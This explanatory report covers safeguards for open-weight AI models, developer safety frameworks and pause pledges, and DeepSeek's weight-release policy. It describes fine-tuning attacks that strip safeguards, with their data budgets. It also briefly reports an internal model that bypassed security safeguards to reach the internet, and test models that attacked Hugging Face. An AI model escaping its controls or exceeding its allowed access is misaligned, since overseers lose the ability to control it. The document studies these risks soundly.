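The most durable safeguard so far is to keep dangerous material out of pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model acquires most of its knowledge. An attacker then has to teach the model the subject, which takes far more data and computing power than bringing out knowledge it already has.

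In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering pretraining data on 6.9-billion-parameter models, which they trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They compiled a list of technical terms related to biological threats and flagged every document that contained at least two of them. The stricter version removed all flagged documents, about 8% of the pretraining data. In the other version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the last part of training and restored those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

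The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on scientific text related to biological threats. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training withstood. Filtering did not observably lower scores on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. An attack of this size took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, so the experiment shows resistance to an attacker with a modest budget, but a government or a large criminal group could afford to train for much longer.

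The filtered models' harmful knowledge also stayed unchanged when the team fine-tuned them on ordinary encyclopedia articles. The same fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text.

A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and gave the models a paper abstract containing the answer to each. The filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking helped defend against this attack, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection across the attacks overall. But no defence they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

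This weakness matters because many AI systems can search the web. It is less serious when the user could have found and understood the same text without help. But a model might still explain a paper the user could not follow, or combine information from several sources.

#### Larger models and finer filters

Discarding whole documents from training data wastes harmless text and misses short harmful passages in documents that look harmless overall. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous abilities because their models, with up to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have any.

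The largest model trained on token-filtered data predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering whole documents had a much weaker effect, equivalent to cutting the computing power to about one-thirtieth. Both effects grew with model size. Undoing the strongest form of token filtering took 13 times as much fine-tuning as undoing RMU, while undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much.

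As models grew, attackers needed a smaller fraction of the original training compute to restore the missing ability. Filtering weakened less than the unlearning method RMU did, so its advantage increased.

Filtering can also work outside language. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes models with up to three billion parameters that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at modelling those proteins but not others, and the effect was greater in larger models.

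*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) found that filtering could be much easier to undo than *Deep Ignorance* might suggest. The study also used medicine as a stand-in, and its models had up to about one billion parameters. At the largest size, an attacker needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to make a filtered model as good at predicting such papers as an unfiltered one.

Glarou and Jaggi then added active suppression to the filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the medical text they had removed. This raised the number of tokens an attacker needed about 20-fold, to 2.09 million, compared with a threefold increase in their smallest model. But 2.09 million tokens is still only about 0.01% of the text used to train the largest model.

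*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) provides another comparison, using a small model trained on English Wikipedia. The table shows how widely the measured effort needed to undo safeguards varies.

| Experiment | Model size | Subject removed | Fine-tuning to undo a safeguard added after training | Fine-tuning to undo filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Biology related to threats | Less than a tenth of the amount for filtering | Substantial resistance up to about 300 million tokens |
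| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million parameters | Biology | 13 million tokens | 85 to 92 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion parameters | Medicine | 0.15 million tokens, on a model that was already filtered | 0.10 million tokens |

These figures measure somewhat different things. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether models could answer questions about a narrow subject. The other two teams measured how well a model predicted text, and counted the safeguard as undone when the model matched an unfiltered one. Medicine is also a broad subject, and a model can learn much of the language of medical papers from other scientific writing, so a filtered model probably has less left to learn. A developer therefore cannot assume that its own filter will provide the resistance measured in one experiment.

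### Withholding separable parts of a model

Filtering removes a subject for everyone, including vaccine researchers with a good reason to use the model. It would be more useful to gather the dangerous knowledge in a known part of the weights, then delete that part from the public download. The developer could keep the complete model on its own servers for vetted users. In principle, deleting the knowledge should be a lasting safeguard because the public files no longer contain it.

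*Gradient Routing* (2024) describes an early version. The researchers confined what a model with 0.7 billion parameters learned from a set of virology terms to a small group of weights, then removed those weights. Even after a little retraining, the model was much worse at predicting text related to biological weapons and only slightly worse at predicting general text.

Shilov and colleagues improved the technique and used it to remove biology knowledge from their Wikipedia model. Restoring that knowledge took 92 million tokens, about as many as for the strictest filter they tried and seven times as many as for RMU. Training took 6% more computing power to reach the same level of general knowledge.

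Separation also tolerates labelling mistakes better. The classifier used to filter out biologically hazardous documents may miss some, and the whole model can then learn from them. With separation, much of what the model learns from missed documents still ends up in the removable part. The classifier also often flags harmless documents. According to Shilov and colleagues, the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of those it flagged were hazardous.

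Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, built a model with removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language. One training run produced versions that would otherwise have required five separate runs. In experiments with models of up to five billion parameters, removing a module worked about as well as filtering, including at resisting further fine-tuning, though the fine-tuning attacks used only about half a million tokens. Roland and colleagues do not know whether the separation would survive at the scale of frontier models, or through the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

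All these methods require a developer to plan the separation before pretraining. Jin and colleagues, at Shanghai AI Laboratory, found a way to add the separation to existing models. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. REX adds new experts, trains the model to move hazardous knowledge into them, and then deletes them. A light round of RMU removes some of the hazardous knowledge that remains.

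In the Qwen 3.5 model, this reduced accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 83.2% to 32.4%. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 82.4% to 77.2%, mostly because the model did worse in biology and health subjects. After 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on the biology questions was only 42.8%, compared with 78.3% for the model treated with RMU alone.

That comparison overstates the public version's durability. Jin and colleagues got 42.8% by fine-tuning the complete model and then deleting the new experts, which also removed much of any hazardous knowledge gained in fine-tuning. Someone who downloads the public model has to fine-tune it after the deletion. When the team fine-tuned in that order, accuracy rose to 63.0%, and in two other models it reached 64.6% and 55.7%. Their main experiments also used harmless instruction data, and an attacker with relevant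 biology texts would probably recover more.

REX held up better on cybersecurity. After deletion and the same fine-tuning, the Qwen model scored 35.9% on the WMDP cyber questions, compared with 57.6% for the original. However, these questions test knowledge, and a model that answers them badly can still be useful for finding flaws in real software.

### Why ordinary tests give only a lower bound

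Developers commonly test for dangerous abilities by giving a model questions or tasks and grading its answers, which tests only one version of the weights. Someone who downloads the weights can test many altered versions and use the most dangerous one. Because they can also leave the weights unchanged, the most capable version available to them is at least as capable as the one the developer tested, and may be much more so. Fine-tuning can also teach the model abilities it never had.

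*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) recommends testing models after changing their weights or internal activity. These tests are useful for hosted models too, because the success of some tampering attacks correlated with the success of new prompt-only attacks.

Tampering tests give a higher and more realistic lower bound. They still can't prove a model is safe, because somebody may later find a better attack, as happened with the 2024 defences. In 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no public evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models with safeguards removed, although OpenAI examined worst-case misuse of gpt-oss in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

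Multiple-choice tests can also overstate what models know. O'Brien and colleagues found that choosing the longest answer every time scored 46% on the original WMDP biology test. They removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and tested models without showing them all the choices together.

### The open technical problems

Casper and colleagues set out 16 unsolved technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models, in five groups:

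- **Training data.** Researchers need to learn which abilities filtering can prevent, and how to filter different languages, images and much larger collections.
- **Resistant training and unlearning.** Developers need safeguards that make harmful fine-tuning costly without damaging useful abilities.
- **Tampering tests.** Evaluators need realistic ways to measure what people can do with altered weights.
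- **Staged release.** Developers need better ways to learn from limited access before they publish the weights.
- **Tracing models.** Researchers need tools to find out where released models and their derivatives go, and how people use them.

How well filtering works depends a good deal on the kind of danger. Casper and colleagues conclude that removing a whole field of science or engineering can give durable protection, but that filtering has done less to prevent toxic language or to remove narrow scientific topics. It was also ineffective in one test on gpt-oss. They leave open whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive cybersecurity, since both draw on much of the same knowledge. Developers therefore have no proven filter for cyber abilities, the area where open-weight models have caused the most immediate concern.

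It is also unclear whether the methods will work at the size of today's strongest open-weight models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has more than 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Larger models may learn more from the few dangerous documents that a filter misses, and might work out dangerous information from harmless text. A developer may discover such a failure only at the end of a long training run, and might then have to retrain the model from scratch. Özcan and colleagues call built-in protections for open-weight models promising, but early-stage and technically demanding.

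## How safety commitments differ between developers

Nobody has yet shown that built-in safeguards can protect a strong open-weight model from a determined attacker, so a developer's promises about what it will do before releasing one matter a great deal. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the Grok models) have published safety frameworks. Mistral, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not published a full framework by June 2026.

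The frameworks differ in which risks they cover, how they define thresholds, and what the company must do when it reaches one. They also differ in who makes the decision, whether outsiders can check it, and whether the company has promised to pause.

### Anthropic's policy in detail

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It deals only with catastrophic risks and describes four capability thresholds:

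- A model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons of a known kind.
- A model can stand in for the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon.
- People rely heavily on AI systems that have enough access and independence to carry out sabotage, and this could make a later global catastrophe much more likely.
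- Models can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress.

These are mostly verbal descriptions, so someone has to judge when a model fits one. None of the four is specifically about cyberattacks, the danger that has caused the most immediate concern with open-weight models.

For each threshold, Anthropic separates what it will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. On known chemical and biological weapons, it promises to keep its existing protections or better ones, including classifiers that block dangerous requests, rewards for people who find jailbreaks, and security against theft of the weights. It recommends that every developer make a strong argument that neither using the product nor stealing the weights would make individuals and small teams significantly more likely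 to cause catastrophic harm. A developer that publishes its weights would have to make that argument without relying on any guardrails.

Anthropic's commitments differ most from its recommendations on automated research. It recommends that developers show that even users backed by the most capable states could not use a model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to research stronger security, log and analyse all critical development work, test its models' behaviour and publish the findings, but it does not guarantee any particular level of safety for models this advanced.

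At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and what to do next. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission. The board and the Trust must approve the decision if it relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other companies' systems.

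Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It must get an outside review only when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the company has removed information that a reasonable safety researcher would need. The Trust can ask for a review at other times. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish their disagreements. About once a year, a third party also audits whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its models are safe.

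Anthropic can change all of these commitments, and no outsider can block it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company has to publish each new version by the day it takes effect and list the changes. It has issued nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Frequent revision is sensible when the technology changes so quickly, but it also means a promise in the current version may have been removed by the time a difficult decision comes.

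### The other frameworks

The table summarises what the other ten developers had published. Most of the weaknesses listed come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard based on evidence up to 3 June.

| Developer | Framework | Notable contents | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Two threshold levels, High and Critical | Leaders can overrule the internal safety group |
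| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | Covers manipulation, misalignment and models used inside the company | Unclear who could halt a release against executives' wishes; no independent audit |
| Meta | Published and updated | Detailed on how harm could come about; covers loss of control | Thresholds hard to measure; no way of auditing compliance |
| xAI | Published and updated | Sets thresholds | No procedure links a crossed threshold to a release decision |
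| Amazon | Published in February 2025 | Covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and automated AI research | Not graded in the index |
| Mistral | No full framework by June 2026 | | Leaders play down severe risks |
| Z.ai | None by June 2026; a joint document with Concordia AI since | | Defers to government guidance |
| Alibaba | None by June 2026 | | Defers to government guidance |
| DeepSeek | None by June 2026; first conditions for releasing weights in December | | Defers to government guidance |
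| Moonshot | Not an original Seoul signatory | | Not graded in the index |

OpenAI's capability thresholds have more definite consequences than most. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework required adequate safeguards before release for a model that reached the High threshold, and also during development for one that reached Critical. The thresholds covered biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI's ability to improve itself.

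The Critical level for cyberattacks is very demanding, according to *OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练”？* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news agency 财联社. A model reaches this level if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and turn them into working attacks. It also reaches this level if, given only a broad goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target.

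xAI shows how little a framework may require in practice. It has published thresholds, but the index's reviewers found that crossing one had no set effect on whether xAI released the model, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding". They also found large gaps in its testing, including no data on whether its models could do AI research.

A common weakness in safety commitments is how they assign decision-making authority. At Anthropic and OpenAI, executives normally make the final decision. The index recommends that OpenAI prevent its leaders from overruling the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews dangerous capabilities. It also recommends that Google DeepMind appoint an executive risk officer and name a clear decision-maker. Executives know the models best, but they are also responsible for revenue and for keeping up with competitors.

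Companies without a framework may still do safety work. The reviewers credited Z.ai with some useful arrangements for responding to incidents and with being more open than other Chinese developers. Alibaba divides safety work between the team that builds its Qwen models and a company-wide security team. But outsiders can't tell from these activities what either company would do if a test showed a new model was dangerous.

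Each company writes its own framework and can rewrite it, within whatever limits the law sets.

### What the AI Safety Index found

The Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for years for slower AI development, graded nine companies in the Summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index. It used 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for extreme risks from future AI), governance, and information sharing.

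The Institute's staff gathered public documents and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the areas they knew about and could decide for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The Institute averaged their grades in each area, then averaged the six areas to get an overall score on the American scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

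| Developer | Overall score | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | No |

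The top company received a C+ overall. Existential safety was the weakest area, with no grade above D+. In the previous edition, from winter 2025, xAI and DeepSeek each received a D. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a fuller framework, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

The grades for safety frameworks are based on four indicators: how a company identifies risks, how it turns them into measurable thresholds, what it does to reduce them, and who is responsible. Some of the lowest grades are hard to interpret. According to the index, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek had no published framework and their ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation, yet Z.ai and Alibaba received a D- and DeepSeek an F. The Institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers can't see whether the reviewers disagreed.

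#### What the grades cannot show

The index measures what companies disclose, and the Institute has no independent way to check most of it. The five companies that answered the survey have the five highest scores. This may be because companies that do more safety work are more willing to answer questions about it, but answering also gives the reviewers more evidence and is itself an indicator, so a careful but secretive company would score badly. The Institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice.

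The Institute could not assess how well companies protect their weights from theft, because companies seldom publish that information. It also says that its method may undervalue safety culture. One of its indicators is whether a company has backed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A company could disagree with that policy and still take great care with its models.

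The index also leaves out Moonshot and Amazon, which make the strongest Chinese and American open-weight models. The Institute chose companies partly from a public ranking of models in April 2026, before Moonshot released K3 and long before Amazon released Ergo.

Since evidence collection closed on 3 June, Z.ai and DeepSeek have published documents on releasing weights, and Anthropic has amended its policy. DeepSeek's F for its framework therefore reflects its position in June, and nobody has yet graded its conditions from December. The new documents could improve some grades, although they show only what the companies intend to do.

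### Do developers that release weights make weaker commitments?

Developers that regularly publish the weights of strong models score lower in the index, on average, than those that keep their best models on their own servers. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, in the first group, average 0.64, while Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, in the second, average 1.90. However, this comparison leaves out Meta, and xAI fits it poorly.

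xAI sells access to Grok and has published weights only for older versions. It scored below Z.ai and Alibaba overall, so hosting a model does not guarantee good safety practice. On frameworks alone, its D is slightly better than the grades of the four open-weight developers, but they had no full framework and xAI had published one.

Meta is an exception in the other direction. It released the weights of its Llama models for years, and during that time it published a safety framework with detailed written commitments, though it has not always followed them. The index ranks Meta fourth.

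Amazon is another example, since it published its framework well before it released Ergo's weights. OpenAI and Google, which have two of the three best-rated frameworks, also publish the weights of smaller models.

Part of the difference in scores comes from what the index measures. One indicator is whether a company stops people from using fine-tuning to remove a model's safeguards, which no developer can reliably do once the weights are public. Releasing weights therefore lowers a company's score on that indicator, however careful it is otherwise. This is a reasonable way to measure risk, but it makes the overall score less useful for testing whether open-weight developers make weaker safety commitments.

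Other explanations for the low scores fit about as well. Three of the four low-scoring open-weight developers are Chinese, and the reviewers criticised all three for leaving safety policy to the government. Three of the four also did not answer the survey. Nine companies are too few to separate these explanations. Releasing weights is a reason to look closely at a developer's safety commitments, but the developer's own documents are better evidence of what those commitments are.

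### How the pledges to pause weakened

A pledge to pause is the hardest promise in a framework to keep, since a company that pauses may lose customers and researchers to competitors. The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to stop unilaterally if a model came close to a red line, a level of risk they had declared unacceptable. Its reviewers wrote that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios observes in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had put anything durable in its place.

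Anthropic's policy change is the easiest to follow because both versions are public. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This commitment did not depend on what competitors did. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) describes the February 2026 version as the most significant update to the policy so far.

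In its current policy, Anthropic pledges to delay development and release if it has built, or is about to build, a model past the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Since several companies now release models of similar strength within months of each other, Anthropic may rarely have such evidence. It also promises to follow its stricter recommendations in some situations where it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same.

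Anthropic's reason is that the danger to society depends on every developer. If it paused while others went ahead with weaker protections, they would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Firstpost reported that the company also told Business Insider it had faced "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

OpenAI has had a similar condition in its framework since April 2025. If a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed and announce the adjustment, and it must keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its decision to follow its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Meta, by contrast, promised in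 its framework that month to stop developing any model it judged to pose a critical risk, but the index lists Meta among the companies that have since retreated.

The argument about competitors has some merit, because a pause by one company does little to reduce total risk if an equally capable model comes out a month later. Accepting this argument also gives less-governed developers influence over more cautious ones, because a careless release by one company gives the others a reason to lower their standards.

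Companies have an incentive to overestimate how close their competitors are, and if every company waits for the others to stop, none will. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. He asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't.

Even a promise that a company may later abandon can have some value. If several companies adopt a practice voluntarily, lawmakers can see that it works and make it compulsory. A pledge to pause is harder to test because it has no visible effect until a company has to pause.

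In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both said they supported having the option to slow or pause frontier development. Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause too. According to the index, all these offers depended on several well-resourced companies, including some in the United States and China, stopping together under terms each could verify. None of the companies had promised to slow or pause before the others did.

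### The delays of late 2026

Later that year, OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed some of their own work without waiting for such an agreement.

OpenAI acted first. On 7 August, it announced that it would suspend any work on its unreleased model Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to 财联社. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gives two reasons for pacing development. In July, OpenAI models undergoing a security test carried out a real attack on Hugging Face, and preliminary evidence suggested that Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

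OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from how well it does, for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. 刘 (2026) reports in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that some of this work had resumed by the announcement, but that OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold. Meanwhile, OpenAI trained and tested models on a smaller scale to see how they behaved and whether its safeguards worked.

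OpenAI used the time to expand its monitoring. The new system is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring requires about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors.

The August pause is the clearest case of a published threshold affecting a company's work, since OpenAI tightened internal security because Astra might have reached Critical. Outsiders still had to rely on OpenAI's own account for much of this. 刘 quotes commenters who asked what evidence would show that the safeguards were good enough, and others who suspected that a company could use a safety pause to explain a training run that was going badly.

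OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models again in September, after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

That month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for slower progress across the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, and that work on preventing risks needed time to keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

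Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next frontier Claude model to January and planned to use the time to improve the alignment of its models and the security of their weights. It moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety projects (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision.

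Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research to make future models more capable. Lotz describes this as an experiment and a small first step towards a speed limit on AI systems that build better versions of themselves.

Anthropic postponed the start of training, and the models it already sold stayed available. Some coverage made the delay sound larger, such as Nolan (2026), whose headline, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, refers to a release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

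Anthropic's policy did not require this delay. The policy allows the company to take extra precautions, and in it Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even when it has no duty to. Anthropic therefore did more in November than it had promised, even though it had weakened its pledge nine months earlier. But a company that delays voluntarily can also decide when to end the delay, and outsiders have no written standard for judging whether it ended too soon.

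The delay could set Anthropic back six weeks against its competitors if they kept going and its new model came out that much later as a result. Six weeks is nearly half of the three-month lead that the best hosted models had over open-weight ones in early December. Investors did not seem worried. According to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, and its shares rose on news of the delay.

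In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026), who wants slower development, supports much of the legislation that Amodei proposes but considers even Anthropic's idea of good practice woefully inadequate. Amodei hopes that careful work by a leading company will push others to match it. Mowshowitz replies that staying in the lead also pushes other companies to build powerful AI faster.

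OpenAI published its own essay on the same day as Amodei's. OpenAI announced no new pause, but said it had lost ground to competitors because it had earlier halted training and testing of its most capable models. It proposed that companies agree on a series of limits and pass each one only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a news site's summary of the essay, notes that OpenAI wants the first check to test how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI has not said where the first limit would be or what evidence a company would need to pass it.

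## How developers decide whether weights may be released

OpenAI's proposed checks would apply while companies are building more capable models. Once a model is finished, a developer that publishes weights must also decide whether to make it available to everyone, and it can't undo a release. Rules written for this decision are new. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) came out on 31 July, Tse and colleagues published Concordia AI and Z.ai's framework in November, and DeepSeek set out its conditions on 3 December.

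To decide whether to release a model's weights, a developer can compare the model with those people can already download and ask what its release would add. It can also set a red line in advance and check how close the model comes to it. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model because downloadable models keep improving while the red line stays fixed.

### DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026

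DeepSeek posted a 12-page document, the *DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary*, on its website's transparency page. *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026) describes it as the public summary of an internal framework for managing the risks of the company's own models. The document was gone from the site by 4 December, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (观察者网, 2026), which includes screenshots of the page from before and after the removal but gives no reason for it. Users had saved copies, and the Chinese press had already described the contents in detail. Until DeepSeek explains the removal, outsiders can't be sure that the rules are in force.

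DeepSeek begins by promising to keep publishing weights. It lists much the same benefits as Tse and colleagues, in the same order: faster research, economic innovation, more transparency, local control of data, and less dependence on any single provider. Even so, 观察者网 reports that many developers worried DeepSeek might stop.

DeepSeek offers its models as a hosted service and as downloadable weights, mostly under the permissive MIT licence. According to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), each channel needs its own approval, so a model that the company clears for its website and API doesn't automatically qualify for release as weights. Separate approval is needed because the guardrails on DeepSeek's servers aren't included with downloaded weights.

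#### What DeepSeek tests

The policy covers four kinds of risk:

- Cyberattacks, especially large-scale ones.
- Chemical and biological weapons, where the concern is that a model makes them easier to design, develop, obtain, spread or use.
- Harmful manipulation, in which a model persuades or deceives large numbers of people, or sways people who make important decisions.
- Loss of control, which means that people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. DeepSeek includes self-replication, self-improvement, deception, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and attempts to gain power.

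In each area, evaluators ask in turn what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in the chosen channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) explains that DeepSeek separates ability from tendency because a model that can deceive people but isn't inclined to is a different case from one that does so readily.

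That distinction is more useful for a hosted model than for published weights. Fine-tuning can cheaply change a model's tendencies, as when people remove refusals, so a reassuring answer to the second question may not hold for long after release.

Before releasing any model's weights, DeepSeek must also test the model with its guardrails switched off. This tests something closer to what a downloader gets than a test of the DeepSeek website would. But it doesn't cover everything a downloader can do, because it removes only the filters around the model and leaves its refusal training, which a downloader can also remove.

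#### The three tiers

DeepSeek then compares the candidate with two groups of existing reference models. The first contains the strongest models that anyone can download at the time, and the second contains the leading models available only through controlled access, such as an API. The comparison places the candidate in one of three tiers and determines how strictly DeepSeek treats it.

| Tier | How the model compares in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
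|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | The usual safety assessment |
| L2 | At least as strong as the strongest open-weight model, but weaker than the frontier models | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards, a test without guardrails, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At least as strong as the frontier models | Approval by the ethics committee, and a red-line analysis that shows a safety margin |

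DeepSeek assigns a separate tier in each risk area and doesn't use overall benchmark rankings, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). A model can trail in general ability and still be among the best at finding software flaws, which an average would hide.

A red-line analysis assesses whether the model could cause an outcome that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. The company takes its red lines from the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, which Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory published in July 2026. The four risk areas have five kinds of red line because chemical and biological dangers share an area but have one each. The analysis covers where people would use the model, who might cause harm with it and what the model makes possible.

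The safety margin is the distance between the red line and the risk that remains after safeguards. At L3, DeepSeek may publish the weights only if the analysis shows such a margin and the company has recorded it internally. DeepSeek hasn't set a numerical size for the margin or promised to publish the analysis, so much is left to the judgement of the people who write the record. In *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, 程 (2026) says the real tests of the policy include how the margin is measured and whether DeepSeek keeps up its testing without guardrails.

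DeepSeek must support each decision with a written risk estimate that covers how severe the harm could be, how likely it is, how uncertain the estimate is and why, what the model adds to existing risk, and how much risk has built up over successive releases. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek won't release the model. It can then pause, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability, as 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports.

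Removing an ability from a model is hard, particularly in cybersecurity, where researchers have not yet shown that any filter works. DeepSeek plans to try, and 观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent had also recently announced measures to make their advanced models less capable of cyberattacks, because of the risks of publishing weights.

#### Who decides, and what outsiders will see

A new AI Science and Technology Ethics Committee makes the decision at L2 and L3. It has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee can invite outside experts when necessary, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. It also receives reports of serious incidents and reviews major changes to the policy.

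DeepSeek separates the teams that evaluate models from the teams that release them, which should make it harder for a product manager to rush a test. But the committee that weighs the results is internal, and some of its members work on the products whose release they judge. 刘 doubts whether companies will enforce their own rules strictly when safety and commercial interests conflict.

DeepSeek has promised that the model card for every release will include a statement that it has evaluated the model under the policy. The statement must name the risk areas covered, summarise the results, including those of outside testers, and give the reasons for the decision to release. This is the easiest promise to check, because anyone will be able to see whether the next model's card contains the statement and explains the decision in any detail.

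Some of the safeguards in the policy are less convincing. For L2 models, DeepSeek rightly promises to favour measures that keep working after release. However, its list for open weights includes licence and acceptable-use terms that cover the four kinds of harm, even though the MIT licence it normally uses allows almost anything. The company also says it cleans and filters its pretraining data. If that includes removing technical knowledge about weapons, the kind of filtering that has proved most durable, the weights would retain much less of that knowledge.

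### How a relative limit moves

The comparison with the strongest open-weight model has a side effect, which an example can show. The figures here and in the table are invented. Suppose a test of hacking ability is scored from 0 to 100, and experts put the red line at 75. A cautious developer wants a five-point safety margin, so it sets itself a fixed limit of 70.

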